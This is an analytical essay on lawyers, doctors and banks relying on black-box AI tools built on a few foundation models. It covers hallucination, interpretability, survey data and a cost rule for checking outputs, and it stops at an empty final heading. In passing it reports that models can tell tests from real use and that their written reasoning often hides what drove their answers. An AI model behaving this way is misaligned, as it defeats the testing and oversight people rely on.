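# Professional Dependence on Black-Box AI Tools from a Few Large Companies

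## What the concern is and how these tools reach professional work

Lawyers, doctors, programmers, auditors and officials now use AI systems in work that affects other people, but they mostly cannot examine how those systems arrive at an answer. Such systems are called black boxes because users can see the inputs and outputs but not the process between them. Companies build most of these tools on foundation models, which are large general-purpose AI models that can serve as the base of many products. A handful of companies supply the most widely used foundation models. The concern covers both the mistakes that individual professionals fail to catch and a whole profession's dependence on the same few systems. Law is a good place to begin because lawyers have adopted the tools quickly and the makers of legal products disclose a fair amount about the underlying models.

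### A research memo and the companies behind it

Suppose a litigator at a mid-sized American firm needs to know whether her client has waited too long to sue a builder. She asks CoCounsel Legal, a research and drafting product from Thomson Reuters, which also owns the legal database Westlaw. The software breaks the question into steps, searches Westlaw and drafts a memo with citations. She opens some of the cited cases, corrects the draft and advises the client.

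Professionals now use these tools routinely. When Thomson Reuters (2026) released the current version of CoCounsel to American customers in August, one million professionals in 107 countries relied on it, by the company's own count. The route from the machines to the client involves six parties, and each knows something different.

| Layer | In this case | What people there know | What they generally do not know |
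|---|---|---|---|
| Computing centre | A cloud company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft | Load, outages, who rents the machines | Whether the memo is right |
| Foundation model | Anthropic, the supplier | How it trained the model, its internal test results, when the model will change | The client's matter, and whether the advice later proved wrong |
| Product | Thomson Reuters | Its own instructions to the model, the legal sources it feeds in, its own tests | What went into the supplier's training |
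| Deployer | The law firm | The contract, its own rules on use | The error rate on its own kind of work, unless it measures it |
| Professional | The litigator | The facts, the law she has read, the draft and its citations | Which questions the tool handles badly |
| Client | The company she advises | Its own business, the advice | Often, whether anyone used AI at all |

Thomson Reuters built the product on the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for running its Claude models through multi-step tasks. In a statement to Artificial Lawyer (*Thomson Reuters, Anthropic + A Surprise Video*, 2026), Thomson Reuters called itself a customer of Anthropic and said it adds the legal content, the logic that decides which step comes next, the verification layers and the workflow controls. These additions make the product more than a rebranded Claude, but they also mean that the quality of the memo depends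 on both companies' work. A litigator who finds a wrong sentence usually can't tell which company's part failed.

Competing products draw on many of the same suppliers. Harvey's *Subprocessor List* (2026), a register of the outside companies that handle its customers' data, names Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Anthropic and the voice company ElevenLabs as AI providers. Clio, another maker of legal software, includes Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI among its AI providers. LexisNexis (2026), the main rival to Westlaw, lists Anthropic and Microsoft for AI functions in one product, Knowable Insights, and also lists OpenAI for that product. A firm that buys two of these products for a second opinion may be paying for the same model twice. The registers do not show how often that happens, because they list which companies may handle the data but not how much of the work each one does.

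One partial exception is Thomson, a language model that Thomson Reuters (2026) announced four days after the CoCounsel release. The company trained it for $40 million on top of an open-source model, owns it, and decides when it changes. For now, CoCounsel uses Thomson only to review large batches of documents and uses outside models for its other functions. Law firm administrators can also choose a different model for document review, according to SiliconANGLE's *Thomson Reuters launches proprietary AI model for legal work* (2026). Deployers can therefore sometimes choose the underlying model, but choosing well would require knowing how each option performs on their own documents.

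Many firms know less about the AI tools their staff use than the table suggests. A Thomson Reuters survey covered in Legal Tech Monitor's *Thomson Reuters Future of Professionals Report Warns of Widening Gap* (2026) found that 34% of professionals use AI tools that their organisation has not approved and cannot see. The share was 41% among those who think their organisation is moving too slowly on AI. Clients know even less. The Thomson Reuters Institute's *2026 AI in Professional Services Report* (2026) describes corporate clients who want their outside firms to use AI but largely have no indication whether they do.

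### Why a fluent answer can be false

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. The developer first fits the model to an enormous body of text, a stage called pretraining, and later adjusts it to follow instructions and give answers that people find helpful. As *A practical risk framework for large language model use* explains, the model predicts plausible continuations and does not retrieve verified facts. These continuations are often true, but the false ones, usually called hallucinations, read just as well.

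In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

The same group gave a mathematical account of such errors in *Nature*. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, compare writing a statement with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. They turn the model into a judge by looking at how probable it makes each statement, and test the judge on a mixture that is half valid statements and half random errors. They then prove that

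error rate of the model ≥ 2 × (error rate of the judge) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here V is the set of valid statements, E is the set of plausible but erroneous ones, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the training text. Both corrections are small in the cases that matter, since a birthday has 364 wrong dates for each right one, and pretraining tends to keep δ low. If the judge errs on 10% of the mixture, the model will therefore produce errors at least about 20% of the time. When the facts follow no pattern, the judge does little better than chance, so the minimum error rate is high.

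The result holds even if the training text contains no mistakes. In a simplified setting, the hallucination rate after pretraining is at least the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text, so if 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should invent at least 20% of birthdays. Capitals of countries appear very often, and models rarely get them wrong. By the same reasoning, a model should be more reliable on a famous Supreme Court decision than on an obscure county court order, although lawyers mostly need help with the obscure material.

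Later training could teach a model to output "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that the industry's tests discourage this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. An answer with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, while an abstention earns zero. If a wrong answer lost three points, the same guess would average −2.2, and answering would score better than abstaining only above 75% confidence. On one set of factual questions, an OpenAI model answered nearly everything and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. It still scored slightly higher on accuracy than another OpenAI model that made far fewer errors because it often abstained. Human ratings add to the pressure to answer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that the people who rate answers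 during training often prefer confident, fluent ones to hedged ones.

Researchers disagree about whether hallucination can be eliminated. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. OpenAI argues in *Why language models hallucinate* that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain. These claims conflict less than they seem to, because the proof counts any mismatch with the correct answer as a hallucination, presumably including "I don't know." For a working lawyer, the differences between models matter more. In *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, researchers asked 57 models about invented species of microbe and explicitly allowed "NA" as a reply. The share of made-up answers ranged from 0.5% to 92%. The task was very different from legal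 work and the worst performer was a small model, but experience with one model is clearly a poor guide to another.

Legal products try to reduce errors by having the model search a trusted database before it writes. This helps, and Kalai and colleagues count it among the effective remedies, though their analysis of errors also applies to models with search. Searching makes the memo less likely to cite an invented case, an error that has embarrassed lawyers in court. The memo can still cite a real case for something the court did not hold. Thomson Reuters sells a feature that checks for this problem, which suggests the company does not consider search alone enough.

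### Renting an answer instead of owning a program

A firm that installs ordinary software has its own copy, which behaves the same way until the firm updates it. The firm can therefore test it once and rely on the result for a while. With a closed model, the weights (the learned numbers that determine the model's behaviour) stay with the supplier. The firm sends each request to someone else's machines and gets back the output of whatever version is running there that day. Lawyers have used remote databases such as Westlaw for decades, but a reader can compare a judgment in Westlaw with the court's own text, whereas a newly generated paragraph of analysis has no original to compare it with.

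Product makers can also change the systems behind their tools on their own timetable, as Harvey and Thomson Reuters both did. In May 2025 Harvey told customers, in its *Subprocessor Update FAQs* (2025), that it was adding Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude because its engineers had found that they improved results in certain contexts. The change may well have improved the product, but it meant that a firm's earlier tests of Harvey described a somewhat different system. Thomson Reuters made its change more gently. LawNext's *Thomson Reuters Opens Early Access to the Next Generation of CoCounsel Legal* (2026) describes a toggle that let American customers move between the old and new versions during early access.

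### How many professionals use them

Surveys from 2026 show that use is common and growing fast, but their headline figures measure different things. *Texas attorneys AI use more than doubled since 2024* (State Bar of Texas, 2026) reports that 62% of attorneys surveyed use AI, up from 30% two years earlier. The users' most common purpose is legal research. Among them, 63% use ChatGPT and 30% use Westlaw or CoCounsel, so the general chatbot is more widely used than the specialist product in the example above.

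8am, a company that sells software to law firms, surveyed about 1,300 legal professionals in September and October 2025, according to LawNext's *AI Adoption Among Legal Professionals Has More Than Doubled in a Year* (2026). Of those surveyed, 69% said they use general-purpose AI tools for work, up from 31% a year earlier, while only 46% of firms had adopted such tools. The D.C. Bar, citing the same survey, reports that 54% of firms offer no structured training in AI.

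The Thomson Reuters Institute looked beyond law to tax, corporate risk and government, and asked respondents whether their organisation uses generative AI. Forty per cent said yes, up from 22%. The 1,514 respondents came from lists that Thomson Reuters supplied and were screened for familiarity with AI, so the true figure for these professions may well be lower. Two of these three surveys come from companies that sell AI products. None of the three measures how much respondents relied on AI output, so a lawyer who tidies an email with ChatGPT counts the same as one who files what it drafts.

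### The concern as an argument

In *AI and the Risks Beneath the Surface*, Grant Schoen, a law student at Arizona State University, warns that many legal tools depend on the same few external systems, which firms can neither audit nor truly control. Schoen offers no measurements. The full argument has five premises, which are easier to judge separately.

1. Professionals use AI outputs in tasks where an error can do serious harm.
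2. Their checking does not track where the tool fails.
3. Using the tool erodes the skill they need to check it or to work without it.
4. Because suppliers are few, many users share the same errors and the same interruptions.
5. People outside the supplier cannot adequately test a closed model.

The conclusion is that the total risk is greater than any single user can see from their own desk.

The first four premises are empirical. The fifth is too, once someone defines "adequately", which a hospital and a marketing department might reasonably define differently. Each premise needs its own evidence, and the adoption surveys bear only on the first.

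The uneven performance of AI gives the second premise some initial plausibility. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, call this performance "jagged" because leading systems do well on some difficult tasks and fail on others that look simpler. A professional who checks most carefully where a human junior would struggle may therefore be checking in the wrong places. Experiments are needed to show whether professionals do this. Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) contradicts the third premise, concluding from the answers of more than 700 lawyers that AI is not eroding skills. This is weak evidence either way, since people are poor at noticing the slow loss of their own abilities.

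To illustrate the fourth premise, suppose 100 firms each ask their AI tool for a memo on the same question, and each tool has a 2% chance of being wrong. On average, two memos will be wrong, whether or not the firms share a model. If the tools err independently, ten wrong memos at once would be extremely unlikely. If all 100 firms use one model that gives everyone the same answer, there is a 2% chance that every memo is wrong, and comparing memos would not reveal the error. Real products fall somewhere between these cases because each adds its own sources and checks. An outage at a shared supplier can also stop all of them at once.

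Secrecy is only part of the difficulty with the fifth. Bengio and colleagues report that testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish a test from real use. This is also a problem for the suppliers, who have full access to their own models.

The premises can fail separately, with different consequences. If professionals checked in the right places, most of the harm from wrong answers would disappear even with a single supplier, though the exposure to outages would remain. If there were fifty unrelated suppliers, each lawyer's risk of over-reliance (accepting a wrong output that a feasible check would have caught) would be just as large, but the errors would no longer occur together. If outsiders could test the models properly, professionals could learn where the weak spots are, which would partly fix the problem described in the second premise. Even if all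 five premises hold, it doesn't follow that professionals should use these tools less. The premises cover only the risk and how much of it users can see, so that conclusion would also require comparing the tool's mistakes with those of the tired associate who would otherwise have written the memo.

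## What makes a tool a black box, and when relying on one is reasonable

A litigator who reads a CoCounsel memo faces three gaps in knowledge about the tool. Nobody, including the engineers at Anthropic who built the underlying model, can yet fully explain how it computes its answer. Anthropic also keeps some of what it does know secret, such as the weights and much of the detail of the training data. And the litigator doesn't know which kinds of question the tool tends to get wrong. People use "black box" for all three, which confuses the argument, because a tool can have any one of these problems without the other two.

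### Unexplained, secret or uncharted

AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is a black box even though little about it is secret. DeepMind published the code and weights, and trained the program largely on a public archive of known structures, but no biologist can follow how it computes a protein's shape from its chemical sequence in steps a person would understand. Biologists still know a good deal about where it fails, because the organisers of a blind competition compared its predictions with structures that laboratories had measured but not yet published. Each prediction also includes a confidence score for each part of the structure.

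American courts use COMPAS, a commercial score, in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. It is a black box mainly because the company that sells it keeps the formula secret, and publishing the formula would probably make the score much easier to understand. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin reports in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that three simple rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, predict re-arrest as well as COMPAS does, so the task doesn't seem to require a formula that people can't understand. Outsiders have measured the accuracy of COMPAS without seeing the formula, by comparing scores with later arrests.

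The Framingham risk score, by contrast, is simple and public. Its table gives points for age, blood pressure, cholesterol, smoking and a few other facts, and a doctor can add them up by hand to estimate a patient's chance of heart disease. Its developers derived it from data on residents of one Massachusetts town, and researchers later found that it overestimated the risk for British men. Before that finding, a British doctor could explain every step of the calculation without knowing that the result was too high for his male patients.

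Rudin defines a black box as a function that is either too complicated for any human to comprehend or proprietary. This definition leaves out the British doctor's problem, which is the one that matters most when a tool is in use. His problem depends on the hospital as well as the tool, since one hospital may have tracked the tool's failures on its own patients while another has never checked.

Secrecy makes the charting harder. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), a tutorial that Rudin co-wrote, reports that Google replaced the official air quality index with an outside company's proprietary model during the 2018 California wildfires. Residents deciding whether to go outdoors could not inspect the new calculation, and Rudin counts pollution models that rated highly polluted air as safe among the harms of black boxes. Banks face a similar problem. The February edition of *Artificial Intelligence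 Consortium minutes* (2026), from a forum on AI in finance run by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), records members' worry that outside suppliers make changes at short notice and give firms little view of how performance shifts. A firm that charted the old version may have to chart the new one from scratch.

The remedies therefore differ. If Anthropic published Claude's weights, the litigator would have an enormous list of numbers but would be no better at spotting a bad memo. Knowing Claude's measured error rate on construction disputes would help her a great deal, even if the weights stayed secret and the computation stayed unexplained.

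### Rudin's case for models that people can read

Rudin thinks professionals should not settle for knowing only a tool's error rate when much is at stake. Her argument runs roughly as follows.

1. In decisions about bail, parole or medical treatment, an error can do serious harm.
2. A professional should therefore rely on a model in such decisions only if she can tell when to trust it.
3. She can tell this only if she can follow how the model reaches its answer.
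4. A separate explanation of a black box does not let her follow it.
5. Developers can nearly always build an interpretable model that is about as accurate as the black box.

She concludes that professionals should use interpretable models. She means models whose developers have restricted their form so that people can use them or so that they fit what is known about the subject. A short list of if-then rules qualifies. A model whose risk estimate can only rise as a certain input rises also qualifies, to a lesser degree. She gives no all-purpose definition because what counts as interpretable depends on the field.

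The fourth premise rests on the distinction between interpretable and explainable AI. According to HealthExec, Boris Babic, I. Glenn Cohen and their co-authors call AI interpretable when the function that makes the decision is transparent and easy to understand. Explainable AI keeps the opaque function and adds a second, simpler one that approximates its outputs. Rudin objects that the second function must sometimes be wrong about the first, since a perfect copy would make the original unnecessary. If the two agree on 90% of cases, one explanation in ten is wrong, and the user doesn't know which.

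A second model can also match the outputs for the wrong reasons. The news organisation ProPublica accused COMPAS of racial bias after fitting its own simpler model, which used race, to the scores. Rudin points out that COMPAS itself may not depend on race, except through race's correlation with age and criminal history. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected a model's answer, have a related weakness. In Rudin's example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same on one photograph of a dog.

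*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that approximate explanations can still improve users' working understanding of a system, raise the combined accuracy of doctors and AI, and help doctors justify their decisions. Rudin is right that such explanations don't reveal the actual computation, but a doctor may not need to see it. An approximate explanation is useful if it helps her predict when the tool will fail, and researchers can test whether it does.

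The fifth premise is the boldest, but Rudin has evidence for it. She worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid from messy records, including accounts of cables that went back to the 1890s. On any fixed set of data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Being able to read the models helped the team much more than the choice of algorithm did, because they could then correct the data and discover false assumptions. Their most accurate predictors were simple in the end.

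However, she makes the claim mainly for structured data, such as tables with columns for age or number of convictions. She accepts that deep learning has major advantages on images, though she thinks developers can build some interpretability into those models too. Language is even harder to handle with interpretable models, and nobody has written a short list of rules that drafts a usable legal memo. Where a readable model is just as accurate, even people comfortable with black boxes should prefer it, so the third premise hardly matters. Tools like CoCounsel have no such alternative, so the case against relying on them has to rest on the third premise.

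### Why professionals may rely on what they cannot follow

The demand that machines give their reasons is older than deep learning. Alex John London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, traces it to expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists. Their designers wanted them to justify each recommendation using a model of causes in the field and principles for acting on that model.

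London replies that medicine often lacks this knowledge itself. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and they had good grounds to, because they could observe that it did. He argues that when knowledge of causes is incomplete, producing and verifying good results can matter more than explaining them. Unlike Rudin, he also holds that the most powerful techniques often do sacrifice explanation for accuracy.

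Doctors have also made the opposite mistake. In the 1980s they gave drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats to people who had survived heart attacks, because such beats can precede sudden death. This reasoning was sound but incomplete. When the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared several of these drugs with a placebo, more patients died on two of them than on the placebo.

Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, justify this kind of trust with a theory they call computational reliabilism. A doctor is justified in believing an algorithm's result if it came from a reliable process, meaning one that gives correct results most of the time. She needs evidence of reliability but doesn't need to see how the algorithm works inside. The evidence can include formal checks of the software, tests of whether small changes in the input upset the result,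 a history of successful use, and the judgment of experts who know the method. Durán and Jongsma also caution, in a point their critics sometimes overlook, that being justified in believing a result isn't enough to justify acting on it, because the right treatment also depends on what the patient wants and how much harm a mistake would do.

The philosopher John Hardwig argued more generally in "Epistemic Dependence" (1985) that if A has good reasons to think that B has good reasons for a claim, then A has good reasons to believe it, even if A could not understand B's reasons. One of his examples is a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work alone. The litigator likewise relies on an accountant's valuation, and the accountant relies on a laboratory's soil report. No profession could function if people had to follow all the reasoning they relied on, so the third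 premise seems too strong.

Rudin still has a good argument for readable models, because professionals usually have to combine a tool's answer with facts the tool never received. COMPAS leaves out how serious the current crime is, so judges must account for that themselves, but Rudin suspects many don't know it is missing. A readable model would make the omission obvious. COMPAS also needs more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error, compared with 2% for a model that needs only two inputs. Accuracy measured on clean data will therefore overstate how well the tool performs in a courthouse.

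These are serious problems, but thorough tests could expose them. Researchers could measure the decisions judges make using the score, typing errors included, instead of the score alone. The reply shows that a weak test is a poor substitute for understanding, which is narrower than the third premise. Blackman reached a similarly divided view after reviewing the medical debate, finding the arguments compelling against black boxes that act on their own but insufficient to rule out every medical tool that lacks an explanation.

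### A tested opaque tool and an untested clear one

A hospital that wants software to flag patients who may deteriorate overnight might have two options. The first is a neural network that nobody can explain, but the hospital has tested it on the records of 10,000 past patients, and it was wrong about 4% of them. The second is a point score based on pulse, temperature and breathing rate. Every doctor can see why each item is there, but nobody has compared its warnings with what happened to patients.

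If the hospital had to choose immediately, London and Durán and Jongsma would favour the neural network, and they would be right. Doctors can read the points system and may notice that it ignores a relevant drug, but without testing it they can't tell whether it misses one deteriorating patient in fifty or one in three. Rudin could fairly object that this choice leaves out what she wants, a model that is both readable and tested. The hospital could score its 10,000 old records with the points system within days, and if the results came close to the neural network's, it should use the points system.

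The hospital also needs to examine the 4% error rate. If 4% of patients deteriorate, a tool that never raised an alarm would have the same error rate, so the hospital must count missed cases and false alarms separately. The average can also hide a group of patients for whom the tool is much less accurate. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 patients are on dialysis, and the tool is wrong about 23% of them but only 3% of everyone else. It would make 115 errors in the first group and 285 in the second, which is still 4% overall. A kidney specialist who relied on the average would badly underestimate how often the tool is wrong about dialysis patients. And if the figure came from another hospital or from last year's version of the tool, the hospital might know almost as little about the neural network's accuracy as it does about the point score's, and nobody could inspect the network's reasons.

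Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) appears to take a similar view. According to *Building AI The Right Way* (2026), the law firm Lewis Silkin's account of a recent FCA report, the regulator is concerned about firms that focus only on explaining how a model works and do not demonstrate good outcomes.

### Chatbots on tasks that nobody has tested

London's defence of relying on opaque tools depends on a record of test results, which applies only to a particular tool used for a particular purpose. Doctors who prescribed aspirin knew the substance, the dose and the complaint. A lawyer who asks ChatGPT whether an unusual indemnity clause survives a merger has no comparable record. The supplier has tested the model on many other tasks, but the model's performance varies unevenly between tasks, so those results are an uncertain guide to this one. The supplier may also have changed the model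 since testing it. London's defence therefore doesn't cover most of what professionals ask a general chatbot.

Doctors also prescribe drugs for conditions the drugs haven't been properly tested on. This is sometimes reasonable, but doctors start with a fixed substance whose side effects and safe doses they know from other trials. The less those trials resemble the new use, the weaker the case for prescribing the drug. Similarly, general test results give a chatbot user some evidence, and they give her more when her question is closer to the tested ones.

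A professional's own experience with a tool is also evidence, but it is easy to overrate. A lawyer who has used a chatbot two hundred times without trouble may have checked only fifty of the answers properly, and she is likely to count any errors she missed as successes. Even if all fifty checked answers were correct, the true error rate could be as high as about 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. This assumes that the fifty were a random sample of the same kind of question, put to the same version of the model.

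Hardwig's argument does not justify the lawyer's reliance on the chatbot either. It works only when someone in the chain has good reasons for the particular claim, as the soil laboratory does after testing the soil. When a chatbot composes a new paragraph about an indemnity clause, no person at the supplier has considered the clause, and the chain ends in a computation. Only a record of reliability could replace the missing expert. But if the chatbot cites a real judgment and the lawyer reads it, she can reasonably rely on it, because a judge did consider the question.

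Chatbots will also give reasons when asked, but whether those reasons make the tool less opaque depends on what they are supposed to explain. Rudin separates explaining how a model works from explaining how the world works, and a chatbot's stated reasons are poor evidence of how the model works. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) arranged the sample questions in a prompt so that the right answer was always option A. The models then leaned towards A on new questions, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern.

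Later models that write out long reasoning before they answer had the same weakness. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Newer models may do better, but users can't easily tell whether they do.

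The same text can be useful as an argument about the law. If the chatbot's output is that the clause survives because a certain statute transfers all contractual rights, the lawyer can read the statute to check whether it does. She can do this whether or not that sentence played any part in producing the answer. If she doesn't check, she gains very little from the text.

### What British financial firms report about their own understanding

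Banks and insurers are a good test of how well professionals understand these tools, since regulators have long expected banks to understand the models they use. The Bank of England and the FCA surveyed 118 firms for *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). Among firms that used AI or planned to within three years, 46% said they only partially understood the AI technologies they used, and 34% claimed complete understanding. The survey attributed the gaps largely to models bought from third parties.

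Even the 34% calls for some caution, because firms rated themselves and "complete understanding" could mean anything from knowing the mathematics to knowing the error rate. Most of the AI was also of an older kind. Foundation models made up only 17% of uses, while gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, was the most common type at 32%. Of the firms already using AI, 81% used some method of explanation. The most popular methods estimate how much each input, such as income or age, contributed to a prediction. They suit a credit model with thirty columns of data much better than a chatbot that drafts a letter.

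The technology had changed by the time the fourth edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), came out in October. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that generative AI now accounts for 56% of reported systems. It puts reliance on deep technical understanding at 77% for systems that firms built themselves and 24% for third-party systems, but doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of systems or of firms. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) puts reliance on vendor assurances and contracts at 81% for third-party systems that firms rated highly material, meaning a failure would matter a great deal to the business.

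The change from 34% to 24% doesn't show that understanding fell, because the 2024 survey asked how well firms understood their AI, while the later figures describe what they rely on to oversee it. The respondents also changed. There were 196 in 2026, and most of the detailed findings come from the 105 who completed the full survey. The gap within the 2026 survey between systems that firms build and systems that they buy is more reliable, and it matters more because bought systems make up 53% of the highly material ones.

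Some firms no longer aim to understand fully how their models work. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) describes meetings in late 2025 where several participants said their usual way of validating models would not be sustainable as generative AI spread. Tracing how inputs map to outputs, they said, was no longer tenable or fully effective for the more complex models, and several wanted to put more weight on testing and monitoring results. The June edition of the *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) describes a working group that defined explainability partly by whether a system behaves as intended.

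This is close to London's position, which is reasonable for firms that do the testing. The 2026 survey gives some reason to doubt that they do, because controls before deployment were more common than monitoring afterwards. A vendor's assurance can be good evidence if the vendor has tested the current version on the same kind of work. Otherwise the bank is in much the same position as the lawyer with her indemnity clause. The 81% figure doesn't show how many firms are in that position, since a firm may both rely on its contract and run its own tests.

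## Relying too much and too little: definitions and a rule for checking

A professional can learn from a test record how often a tool is wrong, but she still has to decide whether to accept a particular answer, check it first or overrule it. Over-reliance means accepting a wrong AI output when a feasible check or her own judgment would have done better. Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring an output that is right and better than her own judgment.

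### Advice taken and advice refused

| | The advice is right | The advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **She accepts it** | Appropriate reliance | Over-reliance, if a feasible check or her own judgment would have done better |
| **She rejects it** | Under-reliance, if her own answer was worse | Appropriate self-reliance |

Researchers disagree about the condition in the top right cell. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, cite two definitions. The broader one counts every acceptance of a wrong recommendation. The narrower one counts only those where the person would have chosen better alone. Suppose a litigator accepts a memo that misses a judgment no database has published yet. The broader definition counts this as over-reliance, although nothing she could reasonably have done would have helped.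 Now suppose she knows little about shipping law and would have guessed wrong by herself, but could have found the error by reading the cited statute for ten minutes. The narrower definition does not count this as over-reliance, which seems too lenient. Both cases are handled by a definition that counts accepting a wrong recommendation as over-reliance if the person would have chosen better alone or could feasibly have caught the error by checking.

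Experimenters often ask people for an answer before showing them the AI's, to learn what they would have decided alone. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses these first answers to classify decisions. Someone who abandons a right first answer for wrong advice has over-relied, and someone who keeps a wrong first answer despite right advice has shown "incorrect self-reliance". This method distinguishes the two errors clearly, but it is hard to apply to everyday legal work because few lawyers write their own memo before reading the AI's.

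Reliance is a behaviour and trust is an attitude. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that people may have to rely on a system they don't trust much. A junior doctor might think poorly of her hospital's triage software but follow it because the hospital requires her to. A lawyer might admire ChatGPT and still open every case it cites. Surveys of whether professionals trust AI are therefore poor evidence of whether they over-rely on it. Raees and Papangelis found 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively, but 20 of them recruited novices, so most of the measurements don't come from professionals.

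*Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2026) defines dependence as building a tool into one's routine because it is useful, and overreliance as trusting a system beyond what it can do. The 119 software practitioners surveyed mostly described dependence and said they still verified the output. These are self-reports, but the distinction is sound, since a programmer can use an assistant all day without over-relying on it and a judge can over-rely on one she has used once.

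### Good decisions that end badly

The four cells describe how a decision turned out, which is a poor guide to whether it was sensible. Suppose a doctor and a diagnostic tool disagree about 100 patients. The tool is right about 80 of them and the doctor about the other 20, but nothing in the records shows which patients are which. The doctor's best policy is to follow the tool every time. Twenty patients will still get the wrong diagnosis, and a researcher who scored the outcomes could record 20 cases of over-reliance.

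Now suppose the doctor follows the tool for 80 patients picked more or less at random. On average she accepts 64 right diagnoses and 16 wrong ones, and she rejects 16 right ones and 4 wrong ones. She diagnoses 68 patients correctly instead of 80, so she loses 12 correct diagnoses by relying too little. Counting outcomes hides this, because 16 cases of over-reliance and 16 of under-reliance make it look as if she erred equally in both directions.

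*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a definition that avoids this confusion. It measures how often a person follows the AI when the two disagree, and compares this with how often a rational person with the same information would. Following the AI more often than that is over-reliance, and less often is under-reliance. The paper also separates two kinds of loss. A doctor may follow the tool too often or too seldom overall, or follow it at about the right rate but on the wrong patients. Telling her how accurate the tool is may fix the first problem, but the second is harder because she has to recognise the cases where the tool is likely to fail.

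### When a check is worth its cost

Professionals have a third option besides accepting and rejecting, which is to check. Whether a check is worthwhile depends on four quantities:

- *e*, the probability that the output contains a serious error
- *d*, the chance that the check finds the error if there is one
- *L*, the loss if the error gets through
- *c*, the cost of the check

Without a check, the expected loss is e × L. With a check, the professional pays c, and an error still gets through with probability e × (1 − d), so the expected cost is c + e × (1 − d) × L. The second sum is smaller than the first when

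e × d × L > c

The left side is the loss the check is expected to prevent. The rule treats the cost of correcting an error, once found, as negligible.

Suppose a wrong memo would cost $20,000 and checking it would take $50 of a lawyer's time. The table applies the rule to three cases.

| Chance of error (e) | Chance the check finds it (d) | Expected loss with no check | Value of the check | Worth $50? |
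|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | $400 | $360 | Yes |
| 0.2% | 90% | $40 | $36 | No |
| 2% | 10% | $400 | $40 | No |

The lawyer should skip the check in both of the last two cases, but for different reasons. At an error rate of 0.2%, the risk is too small to justify checking. In the last row the risk is as great as in the first, and the only reason to skip the check is that it finds too few errors. She might, for example, have reread the memo to see whether it made sense without opening the cases it cites. She needs a better check, even if it is more expensive. One that cost $150 and found 60% of errors would be worth $240. If no adequate check exists, she should consider doing the work another way.

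The rule also shows why it matters which memos people check. Suppose a firm produces 100 memos. Ninety deal with routine questions and each have a 0.2% chance of a serious error, while ten deal with obscure questions and each have an 18% chance. The average is about 2%. With the 90% check, examining the ten obscure memos costs $500 and prevents an expected loss of $32,400. Examining the other ninety costs $4,500 and prevents an expected loss of only $3,240. A partner who spot-checks ten memos at random also spends $500 but prevents an expected loss of only about $3,600.

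Reliance is indiscriminate when it does not vary with how likely the tool is to be wrong or how much harm an error would do. A lawyer who accepts everything relies indiscriminately, and so does one who gives every memo the same quick read. Acceptance rates don't show whether reliance is indiscriminate, because a lawyer who leaves 90% of her memos unchecked may be relying sensibly if the other 10% are the ones where errors are most likely or would do the most harm.

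### Where the rule gives little help

For most professional tasks, nobody has measured e or d. AI's uneven performance makes e hard to guess, and d may fall as a professional uses AI if they lose the skill needed for the check.

The person who decides whether to check often doesn't bear the loss. If the client bears $19,000 of the $20,000 loss and the firm bears $1,000, the first check in the table is worth $342 to the client and $18 to the firm. A firm that counted only its own losses would skip it. Some losses, such as a patient's death, have no agreed price, and a professional duty may require the check regardless of the calculation.

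The rule also assumes that a check never turns a right answer into a wrong one. Suppose the checker wrongly overturns a fraction f of the right answers, and that each such mistake costs M. The check is then worthwhile only if

e × d × L > c + (1 − e) × f × M

In the first case in the table, if M is also $20,000, the check does more harm than good once f exceeds about 1.6%. A lawyer who opens a cited judgment to see whether it contains the quoted passage will rarely make this mistake, but a doctor who compares a diagnosis with her own impression could easily make it more often. The case for relying more on AI depends largely on how often professionals make this mistake.

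### The case for relying more

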